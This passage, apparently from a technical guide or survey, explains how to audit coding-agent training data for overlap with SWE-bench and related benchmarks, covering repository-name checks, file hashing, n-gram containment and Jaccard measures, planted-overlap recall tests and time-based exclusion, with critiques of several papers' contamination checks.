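Liu and colleagues later trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 12,389 tasks. They describe these as the main set plus the third set, which matches the total (7,500 + 4,889), so the screening covers this model's training tasks too.

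### SWE-Trail and the number of repositories in Pro

In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a new way to collect trajectories. They used 300 issues from SWE-rebench V2, each from a different repository, and collected five trajectories per issue with each method they compared. They evaluated the trained models on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in languages other than Python.

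To check for overlap with SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues compared exact instance IDs and lowercased owner and repository names, and found no shared issues or repositories. Lowercasing the names is good practice, but they don't mention repository renames, transfers or forks.

Comparing instance IDs could hardly have found any overlap between SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Pro, because the two datasets format their IDs differently. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a Pro ID consists of a prefix, a hash and a suffix, while SWE-rebench's IDs end in a pull request number. The conclusion about Pro therefore depends on the repository names.

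Li and colleagues write that Pro's 731 public tasks span 437 repositories. Deng and colleagues, who built Pro, give the number as 11, as do Guo and colleagues, who evaluated their written rules on it. Deng and colleagues also say that each repository contributes between 50 and 100 tasks, so 731 tasks could come from 14 repositories at most. The whole benchmark, including its private parts, covers only 41 repositories.

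It isn't clear how Li and colleagues arrived at 437. Readers can't tell from the paper whether the comparison included the right 11 names, and a search against the wrong list will usually find no overlap. Their conclusion may still be correct, and anyone with the two lists of names could check it quickly.

An auditor can guard against this kind of problem by checking the inputs before looking at the results. The evaluation list for Verified should contain 500 distinct keys from 12 repositories, with 231 of the keys from Django. The list for the public part of Pro should contain 731 keys from 11 repositories. The auditor can also add a few known matches to a copy of the training list, such as `django_django_pr11451` and a Requests task under the old `kennethreitz` name. If the script doesn't flag them, its other results can't be trusted.

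*SWE-Trail* also doesn't report an overlap check for all of its training data. Li and colleagues trained each model on 1,500 trajectories from one method plus a fixed mixture of background data, but they report checking only the source of the trajectories. Any overlap in the background data would be the same for every method, so it shouldn't favor one over another. But it could raise all of the scores, including the 42.82% that their best-known setting reached on Pro.

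### What other papers exclude

Many papers address overlap in a single sentence. Its value as evidence depends on which data it covers, which benchmarks it names, and whether it rules out only shared issues or any shared repositories.

| Work | Data covered | Benchmarks covered | What the authors rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym (Pan and colleagues) | The 11 repositories with runnable tasks | SWE-bench | Shared repositories |
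| SWE-Next (Liang and colleagues) | The repositories selected for the dataset | SWE-bench | Shared repositories |
| XRepoSkill (Guo and colleagues) | Trajectories used to write the rules | Pro and DeepSWE | Shared repositories |
| SWE-Trail (Li and colleagues) | The 300 issues used to collect trajectories | Multilingual and Pro | Shared issues and repositories |
| Arctic-SWE (Liu and colleagues) | Three training sets | Verified | Shared IDs, and shared repositories apart from Flask |

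Liang and colleagues write, "The repositories we selected have no overlap with the SWE-Bench dataset." This claim is about whole repositories, so it is broader than a claim about the 500 Verified issues. It also covers both benchmarks they report scores on, because Verified and SWE-bench Lite are subsets of SWE-bench.

The exclusion matters here because Liang and colleagues took the top 100 Python projects in each category of PyPI, the main index of Python packages, and followed their links to GitHub. Such a list would normally include Django, Requests and pytest. The links may also introduce errors, since a package's page may still point to the project's old address.

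Stating that SWE-bench repositories were excluded wouldn't be enough for a developer who trained on SWE-Next and reported a score on SWE-bench Pro. Liang and colleagues started from 3,971 repositories and excluded those in SWE-bench, which are different from the 11 in Pro. The same applies to SWE-Gym, and a developer who used the larger SWE-Gym Raw collection would need to check the repositories that aren't in SWE-Gym separately.

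Guo and colleagues' claim is easier to verify than most because their trajectories all come from Verified, so there are only 12 repository names to compare with the 11 in Pro. The tasks in their other benchmark, DeepSWE, were written for it rather than taken from public issue trackers, so only repository names, not IDs or pull request numbers, can be used to check for overlap with it.

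## Matching issue text and code

Matching identifiers will miss an issue pasted into a task with a new ID, or a fix copied into an unrelated repository. To find these, the auditor has to compare the issue text and code directly. The methods in this section are lexical, so they match characters or words and ignore what the text means.

### The filters in Clean-PR

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, combined several lexical methods when they built Clean-PR, a training set of about 2 million GitHub pull requests. They used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before fine-tuning, and the finished model resolved 30.6% of Verified. To keep the benchmark out of the pull requests, they applied four filters:

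- They dropped every pull request that came from, or was aimed at, a repository in SWE-bench Lite or Verified.
- They flagged a pull request if any of its source files was identical to any version of a file in the evaluation set, over the whole period the benchmark covers.
- They removed anything that shared a run of 15 code tokens with a gold patch.
- They removed anything whose Jaccard similarity with a benchmark issue was above 0.5.

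The blocklist deals with code that is still in its original repository, and the other three filters are for forks and bundled copies.

This protocol is more thorough than most, but it's hard to tell what the last three filters achieved. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many pull requests each one removed, and their table of cleaning stages has no row for any of them. They describe the filters only for the pull requests and don't say whether they also ran them on the 75,082 fine-tuning examples, which they made from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live.

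### File hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character string. Identical files always get the same string, and different files practically never do. The auditor hashes every version of every source file in the 12 benchmark repositories, then checks whether each training file's hash matches any of these. This takes one pass over the repositories and one over the training data, and requires no similarity threshold.

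Git hashes every version of every file it tracks. An auditor who downloaded the 12 repositories for the commit check can list those hashes without checking out any old commits. Git's hashes aren't plain SHA-256, so the auditor needs to hash the training files with `git hash-object` to compare them.

Hashing finds only exact copies, because changing a single byte gives a completely different hash. For example, pip's maintainers edit import statements in some files of their bundled copy of Requests, so those files no longer match the originals, though the unedited files still do. Different line endings also change the hash, so it's worth making them consistent before hashing. Hashes are nearly useless for tool outputs, because an agent usually sees only part of a file, often with line numbers added. They work best on pull request data and on the files in task environments.

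False matches come mostly from trivial files. Python packages often contain an empty file named `__init__.py`, and all empty files have the same hash, so a naive filter would flag almost any Python project. The auditor should skip empty and very short files.

A genuine match may also be unrelated to a benchmark fix, so it helps to record whether a gold patch edits the matching file and whether the file's version is from before or after the fix.

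### N-gram matching

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. N-gram matching looks for runs that occur in both a training record and an evaluation record, so it can find a copied passage anywhere in a long file. A token can be a word, a piece of text between spaces, or a unit of a model's vocabulary, and the choice affects the results.

Before splitting the text, the auditor normalises it so that trivial differences don't hide a match. Zhou and colleagues, who searched whole trajectories for 13-gram matches, converted the text to a standard Unicode form (NFKC), ignored case, and kept only words and numbers. They treated each Chinese character as a separate token. If a benchmark instruction had fewer than 13 tokens, they searched for the whole instruction.

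The Python code below follows similar rules, except for Chinese characters and short texts. It also calculates containment and Jaccard similarity, which the sections below explain.

```python
import re, unicodedata
from collections import Counter, defaultdict

def ngrams(text, n=13):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text).casefold()
    words = re.findall(r"\w+", text)
    return {tuple(words[i:i + n]) for i in range(len(words) - n + 1)}

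def build_index(evaluation):          # {instance_id: text}
    index, sizes = defaultdict(set), {}
    for instance_id, text in evaluation.items():
        grams = ngrams(text)
        sizes[instance_id] = len(grams)
        for gram in grams:
            index[gram].add(instance_id)
    return index, sizes

def compare(training_text, index, sizes):
    grams = ngrams(training_text)
    shared = Counter(i for g in grams for i in index.get(g, ()))
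    return {i: {"containment": k / sizes[i],
                "jaccard": k / (sizes[i] + len(grams) - k)}
            for i, k in shared.items()}
```

Indexing the evaluation n-grams makes the search practical. Peng and colleagues had 127,153 code trajectories totaling 10.5 billion tokens. Comparing each one separately with 500 instances would take about 64 million comparisons. With the index, the program reads each trajectory once and does about one lookup per token. At a million lookups per second, that takes roughly three hours on one processor, and the work is easy to split across several.

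An instance whose size is 0 has no n-grams, so this code cannot match it. The auditor should list those instances and search for them another way.

Trajectories also need their line numbers removed and their JSON decoded, because either could hide an exact copy of a gold patch. Many agent tools print a number at the start of each line of code, and these numbers interrupt any n-gram that runs across a line break. Edit commands are often stored as JSON, which writes a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. Unless the auditor decodes the JSON first, the n becomes a separate token or sticks to the next word.

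### The Django fix as a test case

The fix for django__django-11451 shows why gold patches are difficult to match. The two added lines have nine tokens if you split them at spaces:

`if` `username` `is` `None` `or` `password` `is` `None:` `return`

A search for matching runs of 13 or 15 tokens can't find a gold patch whose added lines total nine tokens, even in a file that contains the whole fix. Other short gold patches have the same problem.

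An obvious remedy is to search for the patch with its context, since a patch file normally includes three unchanged lines on either side of a change. Above the Django fix, these are the first line of `authenticate()` and two lines that look for a missing username under another field name. The three lines below the fix look up the user in the database and begin to handle the case where there is no such user.

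The patch now has 28 tokens and sixteen 13-grams. The three lines above the fix total 13 tokens, so the first 13-gram is all old code. A filter that matches on any shared 13-gram would flag every copy of the file that contains these lines, whether or not it has the fix.

A 15-gram filter narrowly avoids this problem if the program splits the code only at spaces. If it also splits at punctuation, as the function above does, the same three lines have 18 tokens and the filter again flags unfixed copies. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they split the code or whether their gold patches included context lines, so it's unclear from the paper how their filter would treat this file.

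A better approach is to search only for n-grams that the fix created. The auditor takes the n-grams of the whole file after the fix and removes all those that also occur in the file before it:

```python
fix_ngrams = ngrams(fixed_file) - ngrams(base_file)
```

For the Django fix, this leaves the twenty-one 13-grams that include at least one of the nine new tokens. A fixed copy of the file contains all of them, and an unfixed copy contains none. The method also works for patches that only delete code, because a deletion puts previously separated tokens next to each other.

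These n-grams depend on the surrounding code, so they can miss the fix if someone has pasted it into a different function. For short fixes, the auditor can also search for the added lines alone. This search is likely to return false matches, so the auditor can start with records that also mention `backends.py` or `ModelBackend`.

### Containment

A single shared n-gram shows that two records have something in common, but not how much. Containment measures how much of the evaluation record appears in the training record. If G_e is the set of distinct n-grams in the evaluation record e, and G_x is the set in the training record x, then:

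containment(e, x) = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e|

The result is 0 if the two records share no n-grams and 1 if the training record contains all of the evaluation record's n-grams. Containment is suitable for trajectories because the formula doesn't include the length of the training record.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes how its developers trained two Qwen models on pull requests and agent trajectories, and calls this formula the "leakage ratio". The developers applied the formula to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and to EvalPlus, which extends HumanEval with more tests. For each exercise, they joined the prompt to the reference solution and collected the distinct 13-grams. They calculated the ratio for every training sample and kept the highest value. After looking at some of the strongest matches, they set a threshold of 0.10 by hand. This flagged 24 HumanEval exercises, about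 15% of the total, which they removed from the evaluation. They left the training data unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues removed training data and kept the benchmark intact.

The daVinci-Dev developers handled SWE-bench Verified separately, by removing all pull requests from its repositories. Copies of benchmark code could still have remained in other repositories, which is a realistic possibility because the Python part of the data comes from about 740,000 repositories. *daVinci-Dev* reports no leakage ratio for Verified that would help rule this out. The paper describes the removal only for the pull requests, not for the roughly 74,000 agent trajectories, which the developers collected in environments built from other pull requests.

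An auditor who wants to use the leakage ratio for Verified should change the procedure to calculate containment for the issue and the fix separately. Suppose an issue has 162 words and 150 distinct 13-grams. If the auditor joins it to the 28-token Django patch, the combined text has 190 tokens and 178 13-grams. A training record that contains the entire patch but not the issue would match 16 of these, for a containment of 0.09. That is below the threshold of 0.10, even though the record contains the answer.

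The threshold also needs rethinking. For the issue text alone, a threshold of 0.10 corresponds to fifteen 13-grams, which a single matching run of 27 words would supply. That run could be a distinctive sentence from the bug report or part of an error message that appears in thousands of other reports.

### Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared n-grams by the number of distinct n-grams in the two records together:

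J(e, x) = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e ∪ G_x|

Unlike containment, Jaccard similarity treats the two records alike, so it falls if either contains a lot of material that the other lacks. It is therefore useful for comparing two issues of similar length, but almost useless for comparing an issue with a much longer trajectory.

Suppose a trajectory has 20,000 distinct n-grams, including all 150 from a benchmark issue. The containment is 150/150 = 1, but the Jaccard similarity is only 150/20,000 = 0.0075, so a Jaccard threshold of 0.5 would miss the overlap. Jaccard similarity can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one, so it can't be above 0.5 if one record has more than twice as many n-grams as the other.

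Readers can't interpret a low score without knowing what the auditor compared. Zhou and colleagues report a maximum 5-gram score of 0.0074 between their training instructions and those of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Because they compared instructions with instructions, this is good evidence that no instruction was a near copy. If they had compared instructions with whole trajectories, they could have found the same score even if a benchmark task had been copied in full.

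Even between texts of equal length, the score drops quickly as the wording changes, particularly if n is large. Changing one word in the middle of a text destroys up to n of its n-grams. Take two copies of an issue with 150 distinct n-grams, and change some widely spaced words in one of them:

| n | Changed words | N-grams still shared | Jaccard similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 130 | 0.76 |
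| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 3 | 111 | 0.59 |
| 13 | 4 | 98 | 0.49 |

With 13-grams, changing four words is enough to bring the copy's Jaccard similarity below 0.5, so a smaller n, such as 5, is better for this measure. Zhu and colleagues don't give the value of n behind their 0.5 threshold, so it isn't clear how much rewording their filter tolerates. A search for any shared 13-gram is much harder to evade by accident, because someone would have to change at least 12 words in a 162-word issue, at regular intervals, to break every run of 13.

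### False matches

Most false matches come from text that many unrelated documents share. License headers are the simplest case, since the same paragraph appears at the top of millions of files. Issue templates also cause false matches, because many projects give reporters a form with standard instructions, and some of that wording remains in the issue.

Tracebacks, the error reports that Python prints when a program crashes, are a bigger problem because bug reports are full of them. Here is a typical line from a Django traceback:

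`File "/usr/lib/python3.6/site-packages/django/core/management/__init__.py", line 381, in execute_from_command_line`

The function above splits this line into 16 tokens, which is enough for four 13-grams. Almost any failed Django command could produce the line, so an agent transcript containing an unrelated error could match a benchmark issue on this line alone.

The auditor can remove much of the boilerplate by counting how many training records contain each matched n-gram. An n-gram that occurs in thousands of records from different projects is almost certainly boilerplate, and the auditor can ignore it. The count should be across projects because a real leak can also appear many times in one project's data, for example in a dozen attempts at the same benchmark task.

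Checking the longest unbroken run of shared tokens also helps, because a long trajectory can reach high containment from many short fragments. A shared run of 60 words is hard to explain by chance unless it's boilerplate.

To estimate the rate of false matches, the auditor can repeat the search with issues that can't be in the training data, such as those opened in the same 12 repositories after the data was collected. If the search flags 3% of these, a similar rate among the 500 benchmark issues would produce about 15 false matches. The new issues should resemble the benchmark issues in length and in how often they include a traceback.

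### Rewritten and generated issues

Missed matches are harder to notice than false matches. Lexical methods miss an issue if someone has paraphrased it thoroughly, translated it or written a new description of the same bug. Such rewriting is common in agent training data because developers often use language models to improve the task descriptions.

Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,233 (16.4%) of the 7,500 issues in their main training set. In these tasks, the tests required something the issue didn't mention. For instance, the issue for `audreyr__cookiecutter-964` reported that a tool for creating projects deleted existing files if a hook, a small user-supplied script, failed. Two of the three tests that determined the reward covered a different failure, an undefined variable. The rewritten issue covers any failure after the tool has started creating the project.

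Lexical methods would probably find rewrites like this one, because the model was instructed to add the missing requirement while preserving the original's voice and any code for reproducing the bug. Inserting text at a single point breaks at most twelve 13-grams, so an issue with 150 of them would still have a containment of 0.92. Its Jaccard similarity would fall as the model added more text, reaching 0.44 with a 150-word insertion. Both measures could miss a freer rewrite, and then only a search of the original issue would find the match.

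Searching only the originals isn't enough either, because the rewritten issue text could contain some of the fix. The rewriting model had access to the gold patch. It was instructed to describe what should happen and not how, but no second model reviewed the result.

Language models wrote the "original" issues in R2E-Gym and Scale-SWE, the two pools that supply most of the main training set. According to Liu and colleagues, the model used for Scale-SWE works from the tests. To compare human-written text, the auditor would have to trace each task to its pull request and download any issue the pull request refers to.

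*SWE-rebench V2* has the same problem on a larger scale. Its developers released more than 120,000 additional tasks built from pull requests with no linked issue. According to the methods section, a model writes each problem statement from the pull request description and the patch, and the developers filter out statements that seem to reveal the solution. The introduction, however, suggests that the descriptions serve as the problem statements. If one of these tasks repeated a Verified fix, its problem statement might share no 13-gram with the benchmark issue.

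The pull request description is the best text to match in such cases, but SWE-bench instances don't include it, so the auditor has to download the descriptions for all 500 instances and add them to the evaluation data. Matching the code is usually even more reliable, because developers rewrite issues much more often than they rewrite patches.

N-gram matching misses translated prose, but people normally leave code and error messages in the original language, so it's worth indexing the code blocks in each issue separately. Peng and colleagues added semantic matching, which compares meaning, to catch rephrased test material. Zhu and colleagues also used semantic matching to compare their data with Verified, and the next section discusses their results.

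### Measuring recall with planted overlaps

A few known matches are enough to test an ID script, but a search of text and code needs a larger test with altered copies. The auditor adds these to a copy of the training data and measures the share that the search finds, which is called the detector recall.

The first step is to choose perhaps 50 instances from Verified, including some with very short fixes and some from repositories other than Django. The auditor then inserts each one into an ordinary trajectory in several altered forms:

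| Planted overlap | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| The issue, copied exactly, in the middle of a long record | Whether the search works at all |
| The issue with different spacing, capitals and formatting | Normalisation |
| The fixed file as tool output, with line numbers | Removal of line numbers |
| The fix inside a JSON edit command | Decoding |
| The issue after a model has added a requirement | Tolerance of inserted text |
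| A new issue that a model wrote from the gold patch | Whether text matching finds generated issues |
| The issue in another language | Whether code and error messages are enough |
| The fix with renamed variables | Tolerance of changes to the code |

The planted records should go in before the data is cleaned, so that the test covers the whole pipeline. A search that works on raw text may fail if an earlier step has shortened the tool outputs. Each planted record also needs a label that is excluded from the search, so that the auditor can count the hits and keep the records out of the real training data.

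The auditor should report recall separately for each form of alteration. An overall average depends on the mix of easy and hard cases the auditor planted, so planting mostly exact copies can inflate it. For example, the auditor might report that the search found 50 of 50 exact copies, 45 of 50 rewritten issues and 4 of 50 generated issues.

With 50 cases of each type, the figures are still rough. If the search finds 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 78% to 97%. Even finding all 50 shows only that recall is at least 94%, with 95% confidence. These intervals also assume that real overlaps resemble the planted ones, which is difficult to verify, so the test is better at exposing a broken search than at proving that a search is complete.

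If the auditor changes the thresholds after seeing the results, the final measurement needs a second set of planted instances, because the new thresholds may fit the first 50 better than they fit other instances.

### Order of methods and manual review

It's best to begin with the methods whose matches are easiest to interpret. The settings below are starting points for the auditor to adjust after the planted test.

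| Step | Method | Where to search | What to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | File hashes | Environment files and pull request data | Any match with a file that a gold patch edits |
| 2 | 13-grams created by the fix | All records, including tool outputs | Any match |
| 3 | Exact search for short fixes | Records that mention the same file or class | Any match |
| 4 | Containment of the issue, with 13-grams | All records, with original and rewritten issues | Containment of 0.10 or more |
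| 5 | Jaccard similarity, with 5-grams | Task descriptions only | The 50 most similar pairs, whatever their scores |

Each step should cover all the records, including those an earlier step flagged. This shows where the methods agree and which records contain both the issue and the fix. Those records are much more worrying than ones that contain only the issue or only the fix.

The last step is to inspect the most similar pairs without setting a threshold, because they are informative even if all the scores are low. For each pair they inspected, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the two tasks had the same objective, inputs and required output. If the closest pairs are clearly different tasks, the rest probably are too, at least judging by their wording.

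Automatic removal is reasonable for a dataset like Clean-PR, where losing a few thousand harmless pull requests out of 2 million hardly matters. It's less suitable for a few hundred expensive trajectories, where a person should read each match in context and decide whether the record contains the benchmark task, the same fix in a different task, other code from the same repository, or only boilerplate.

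If there are too many matches to read, the auditor can review a random sample from each step and report the proportion that were real. It's also worth reading some records that scored just below the threshold. If several of those are real overlaps, the threshold is too high.

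## Leakage through shared repositories and near-duplicate fixes

A training set can contain the answers to some SWE-bench Verified tasks without sharing any instances with the benchmark, so comparing instance IDs will not detect this leakage. For example, an agent practicing on an unrelated Django bug may read the two-line guard that fixes `django__django-11451` in a later version of the code. The same fix can also appear in another commit, such as a backport to an older release.

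### What carries over from one task to another

Much of what an agent learns from other tasks in a repository is legitimate. For example, an agent that had practiced on Django tasks would probably use Django's own test runner instead of trying pytest, as GPT-5.4 did on django__django-11905. Knowing about the test runner reveals nothing about any particular fix.

This kind of learning differs from solution leakage because knowledge of the codebase would be as useful for a new Django bug outside the benchmark as for a benchmark task, while a leaked solution helps with only one task.

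| What the training record contains | Example | Useful for a new Django bug? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File layout, conventions, test commands | Login code is in `django/contrib/auth` | Yes |
| A fix to a neighboring issue | Another change to `authenticate()` | Sometimes |
| Fixed code in a later snapshot | `backends.py` with the guard already in it | Hardly |
| The same fix under another identity | A backport of the guard | Hardly |

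Neighboring fixes are hard to classify. Django's login code runs the password hasher even for unknown users, so an attacker can't tell from the response time whether an account exists. An agent trained on a task about that timing would be less likely to break this protection when adding the guard, but it would still have to work out the guard on its own. Other neighboring fixes reveal more of the solution. In *SWE-Exp*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that several SWE-bench instances from one repository can involve closely related or even identical buggy code.

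### Fixes in later snapshots

The base commit of a training task determines which benchmark fixes its code already includes. If the auditor has downloaded the repository's history, Git can answer this for each pair of commits:

```bash
git merge-base --is-ancestor "$fix_commit" "$training_base"
```

The command succeeds if the fix is in the history of the training task's base commit. For a recent snapshot of Django, it will succeed for nearly all of the 231 Django instances in Verified. The command doesn't show whether someone has since rewritten the fixed lines, and it misses fixes that reached the branch under a different hash.

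A fix in the environment is only a possible exposure, so the auditor should count three things separately:

- how many training tasks start from code that contains a benchmark fix
- in how many of those the agent opened the fixed file
- in how many the fixed lines appear in the record, which the search for 13-grams created by the fix can show

The model can learn the fix from a trajectory only in the last case. The first count may be in the thousands while the last is small, so reporting only one of them would be misleading.

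Someone who builds tasks from a later snapshot can also recreate a benchmark task by accident. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) describes several ways to create tasks by breaking working code. One makes random changes to a function, such as removing a conditional. Run on a recent version of Django, it could delete the guard from `authenticate()`. Django's own test for the guard would then fail, and that failure is enough for the tool to accept the bug as valid. The reference solution, which restores the guard, would be the gold patch of django__django-11451.

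Another method does this deliberately by giving a language model a real pull request and asking it to undo the change in the current version of the code. In both cases the task has a new ID and base commit, and a language model writes the issue text. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in their own dataset by excluding all 12 SWE-bench repositories, but they released the tool, so anyone who runs it on other repositories has to make the same exclusion.

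### Training on a single repository

Two groups have trained models on tasks from one benchmark repository and measured the effect on benchmark tasks from the same repository. Neither group set out to study contamination, but their results give a rough idea of how much repository overlap can matter.

Yang and colleagues took a snapshot of SymPy's code from just before January 1, 2022, created 1,276 artificial bugs in it, and collected 700 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then evaluated on the 22 SymPy tasks in Verified from after that date. The snapshot can't contain the fixes for those tasks, so any benefit should come from familiarity with SymPy or from related code.

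They made two comparisons:

| Model | Without SymPy specialization | With SymPy specialization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7-billion-parameter Qwen | 13.6% (700 trajectories from 100 repositories) | 21.2% (700 trajectories from SymPy) |
| 32-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM | 33.3% (no further training) | 42.4% (700 more trajectories, from SymPy) |

Specialization raised the score in both cases, but on only 22 tasks. The percentages are consistent with averages over three runs, with successes out of 66 rising from 9 to 14 for the smaller model and from 22 to 28 for the larger one, or about two more tasks per run. Repeating the runs doesn't add new tasks, and the 95% margin on a rate of 33% from 22 tasks is roughly 20 points either way, though comparing two models on the same tasks narrows it somewhat. The comparison for the larger model also lacks a control trained on 700 more trajectories from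 other repositories, so some of its gain could come from extra training of any kind.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026) reports a larger experiment at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The method needs no tests. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, receives the name of a function and a vague description of a type of bug, and makes some change to the code. It then writes a pull request description for that change and tries to reproduce it from the description alone. As a measure of quality, the method uses the share of the original changed lines that reappear in the second patch.

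They applied this to Django, SymPy and Sphinx, the three largest repositories in Verified. For each one they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 trajectories, of which 5,000 were first attempts and 3,000 were second attempts that recovered at least half of the changed lines. They ran each evaluation with three random seeds and averaged the results. The general data in the table below comes from 121 codebases that Yang and colleagues selected, so it includes none of the SWE-bench repositories.

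| Training data | Django (231 tasks) | SymPy (75 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General, 10,000 trajectories | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| One repository, no filter on patch length | 49.9% | 46.7% |
| One repository, patches of at most 40 lines | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| 4,000 Django and 4,000 SymPy trajectories | 50.1% | 46.2% |
| Teacher model, for comparison | 51.2% | 48.9% |

The Django specialist beat the general model by 6.6 points, or about 15 tasks. Without the length filter, the gap was 4.3 points, or 10 tasks. The smaller gap is probably fairer, because Shen and colleagues tried three filter settings per repository on these same Verified tasks and used the best of the three in their main results.

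There is no clear effect for SymPy. The specialist scored 2.2 points above the general model with the filter and 2.2 points below it without the filter, and the model trained on both repositories did worse on SymPy than the general model. The Sphinx specialist scored 37.1%, compared with 43.5% for its teacher, but the specialist's three runs varied widely.

In a further experiment that supports the Django result, Shen and colleagues varied the share of Django data while keeping the number of trajectories fixed. With 1,500 trajectories, models trained on 75% or 100% Django data did significantly better than those trained on general data. The model trained only on Django data matched its teacher after 8,000 trajectories, while the one trained only on general data still hadn't after 16,000.

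The source of the Django gain is less clear. Shen and colleagues write that their training data contains no information about the Verified issues or their solutions. This fairly describes how they chose the tasks, since the teacher started from arbitrary functions and never received a benchmark issue to solve. But they generated the data from five snapshots of each repository, equally spaced between its earliest and latest commits in Verified, so the later snapshots contain the fixes for the earlier benchmark tasks.

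The pipeline also starts an attempt from every function in each snapshot. In any Django snapshot that includes the guard, one attempt starts from `authenticate()`, and the teacher will almost certainly open `backends.py`. The 8,000 training trajectories are a sample from around 50,000, so they may not include this attempt. Across 231 tasks, though, they very likely include some of the fixed code.

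A smaller leak is in the step where the teacher writes pull request descriptions. Shen and colleagues show the teacher a real example from Verified to demonstrate the format. The teacher could copy details from the example into its description, which then becomes the prompt of a training trajectory. This probably happens rarely, and a search for the 500 problem statements would find most cases.

So the gain of 4 to 7 points on Django combines familiarity with leakage. Shen and colleagues released all the trajectories, so anyone could try to separate the two. One approach is to sort the 231 tasks by whether the fixed lines appear in the 8,000 training records, then compare the specialist's advantage over the general model in each group. If the advantage is the same in both, familiarity explains most of it. Retraining on the earliest snapshot alone would be a cleaner test but take more compute.

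### MindForge's overlap audit

Most training sets overlap with a benchmark far less than a specialist model's does. In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2027) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write new source code that reproduces a command-line program's behavior, given only the compiled program and its documentation. They compared the 562 repositories used for these tasks with the repositories behind each of their evaluation benchmarks.

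Five repositories overlapped, affecting 17 evaluation tasks. None of the five is in SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Repository | Tasks | Passed by base model | Passed by trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | jqlang/jq | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | nushell/nushell | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSWE | tomwright/dasel, owloops/updo, go-task/task | 3 | 0 | 0 |

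The base model passed 11 of the 14 Multilingual tasks and the trained model passed 12; the only change was `jqlang__jq-2750`. Over the whole benchmark of 300 tasks, the trained model gained a little over 5 points, or about 16 tasks, so the overlap can't account for much of the gain. The audit provides little evidence about whether training on a repository helps with its benchmark tasks, because the base model's results left only three of the 14 to improve on.

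Chen, Chang and colleagues list every affected task with both outcomes, which few papers do. They also accounted for jq's rename. Their training list uses the old name, `stedolan/jq`, so a plain comparison of names would have missed nine of the 17 tasks. The main text mistakenly gives two overlapping repositories for DeepSWE and three for Multilingual, while the detailed list has three for DeepSWE and two for Multilingual.

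The paper argues that the overlap is harmless for two reasons. The first is that the agent never saw the original source code, so it couldn't read a fix. The second, that the training commits differ from the benchmark's base commits, is much weaker because the training commits are the latest in each repository and so include past fixes. The compiled jq program would already have the corrected behavior, so the agent could learn what a fix should achieve by running the program, but not how to write the fix.

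### Rules based on time

Splitting the data by time prevents leakage through later code without excluding the whole repository. Chen, Lin and colleagues do this in SWE-Exp, a system that gives an agent written notes from earlier attempts at other Verified issues. The system retrieves the notes at evaluation time and doesn't train the model on them. For each issue, it excludes later notes from the same repository but can still use earlier ones, as well as notes of any date from other repositories.

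The rule reflects the position of a developer, who can learn only from a project's past. It is needed because some notes draw on gold patches. For example, a note on `sphinx-doc__sphinx-8638` explains what "the golden patch reveals" about that bug. The note on a later Sphinx issue could reveal part of an earlier fix if both issues involved the same code.

An auditor applying this rule needs to decide whether to use the date of the issue or the date of its fix. If the maintainers fix an issue reported in April before one reported in March, the fix for the March issue comes after the April task's base commit, even though the March issue is older. The safest version of the rule allows a note only if the fix behind it was already in the repository at the target's base commit, which the Git command above can check.

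One SWE-Exp experiment provides a little evidence about whether seeing fixes to similar issues helps. With DeepSeek-V3, the system resolved 42.0% of Verified using one note per issue and 37.8% using none. It resolved 36.0% when Chen, Lin and colleagues replaced the note with the raw issue text and gold patch of a similar task. Seeing the complete solution to a related issue apparently didn't help, at least when it was in the prompt and the time rule applied. Training on many such solutions could have a different effect.

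The same rule is difficult to apply to training because a single trained model has to attempt all 500 tasks, whereas notes can differ for each issue. To exclude code written after any task, the developer would have to train only on snapshots from before the oldest task in each repository. The developer could instead pick a cutoff, train on earlier code, and report only the tasks after it, as Yang and colleagues did for SymPy. This makes the evaluation set much smaller. In their case, 53 of the 75 SymPy tasks fell before the cutoff.

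### Whether to exclude whole repositories

Many developers remove every training task that comes from the benchmark's 12 repositories. This excludes neighboring issues, later snapshots and backports without anyone having to judge individual cases. It also makes the score more representative. Most users want an agent for their own code, which the model hasn't trained on, and a score that depends partly on training on Django tasks would overstate how well the agent works there.

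Excluding the SWE-bench repositories does little harm to general-purpose agents because there are so many others. The Clean-PR training set of Zhu and colleagues leaves out the SWE-bench repositories and still covers 45,267 others. Variety seems to matter more than any particular project. When Yang and colleagues trained on 700 trajectories from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, the resolved rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories.

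However, learning a codebase is a legitimate goal. Shen and colleagues built their method so that companies could train a model on their own private code, and a team that maintains a Django application might want a model that knows Django well. Excluding a repository from training would make it impossible to measure this benefit on Verified. It can also give false confidence, since copies of the excluded code remain elsewhere.

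The case for excluding shared repositories from training data is stronger when an agent's score will be compared with those of other general-purpose agents. Developers of an agent specialized in one repository should instead use a time cutoff and report that repository's tasks separately. A very small overlap, such as one Flask task among several thousand, hardly justifies retraining, but the developer should still disclose it.

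### Forms of near-duplicate fixes

A near-duplicate fix repeats most of a gold patch under another identity. Developers create such copies all the time in the ordinary course of maintaining software:

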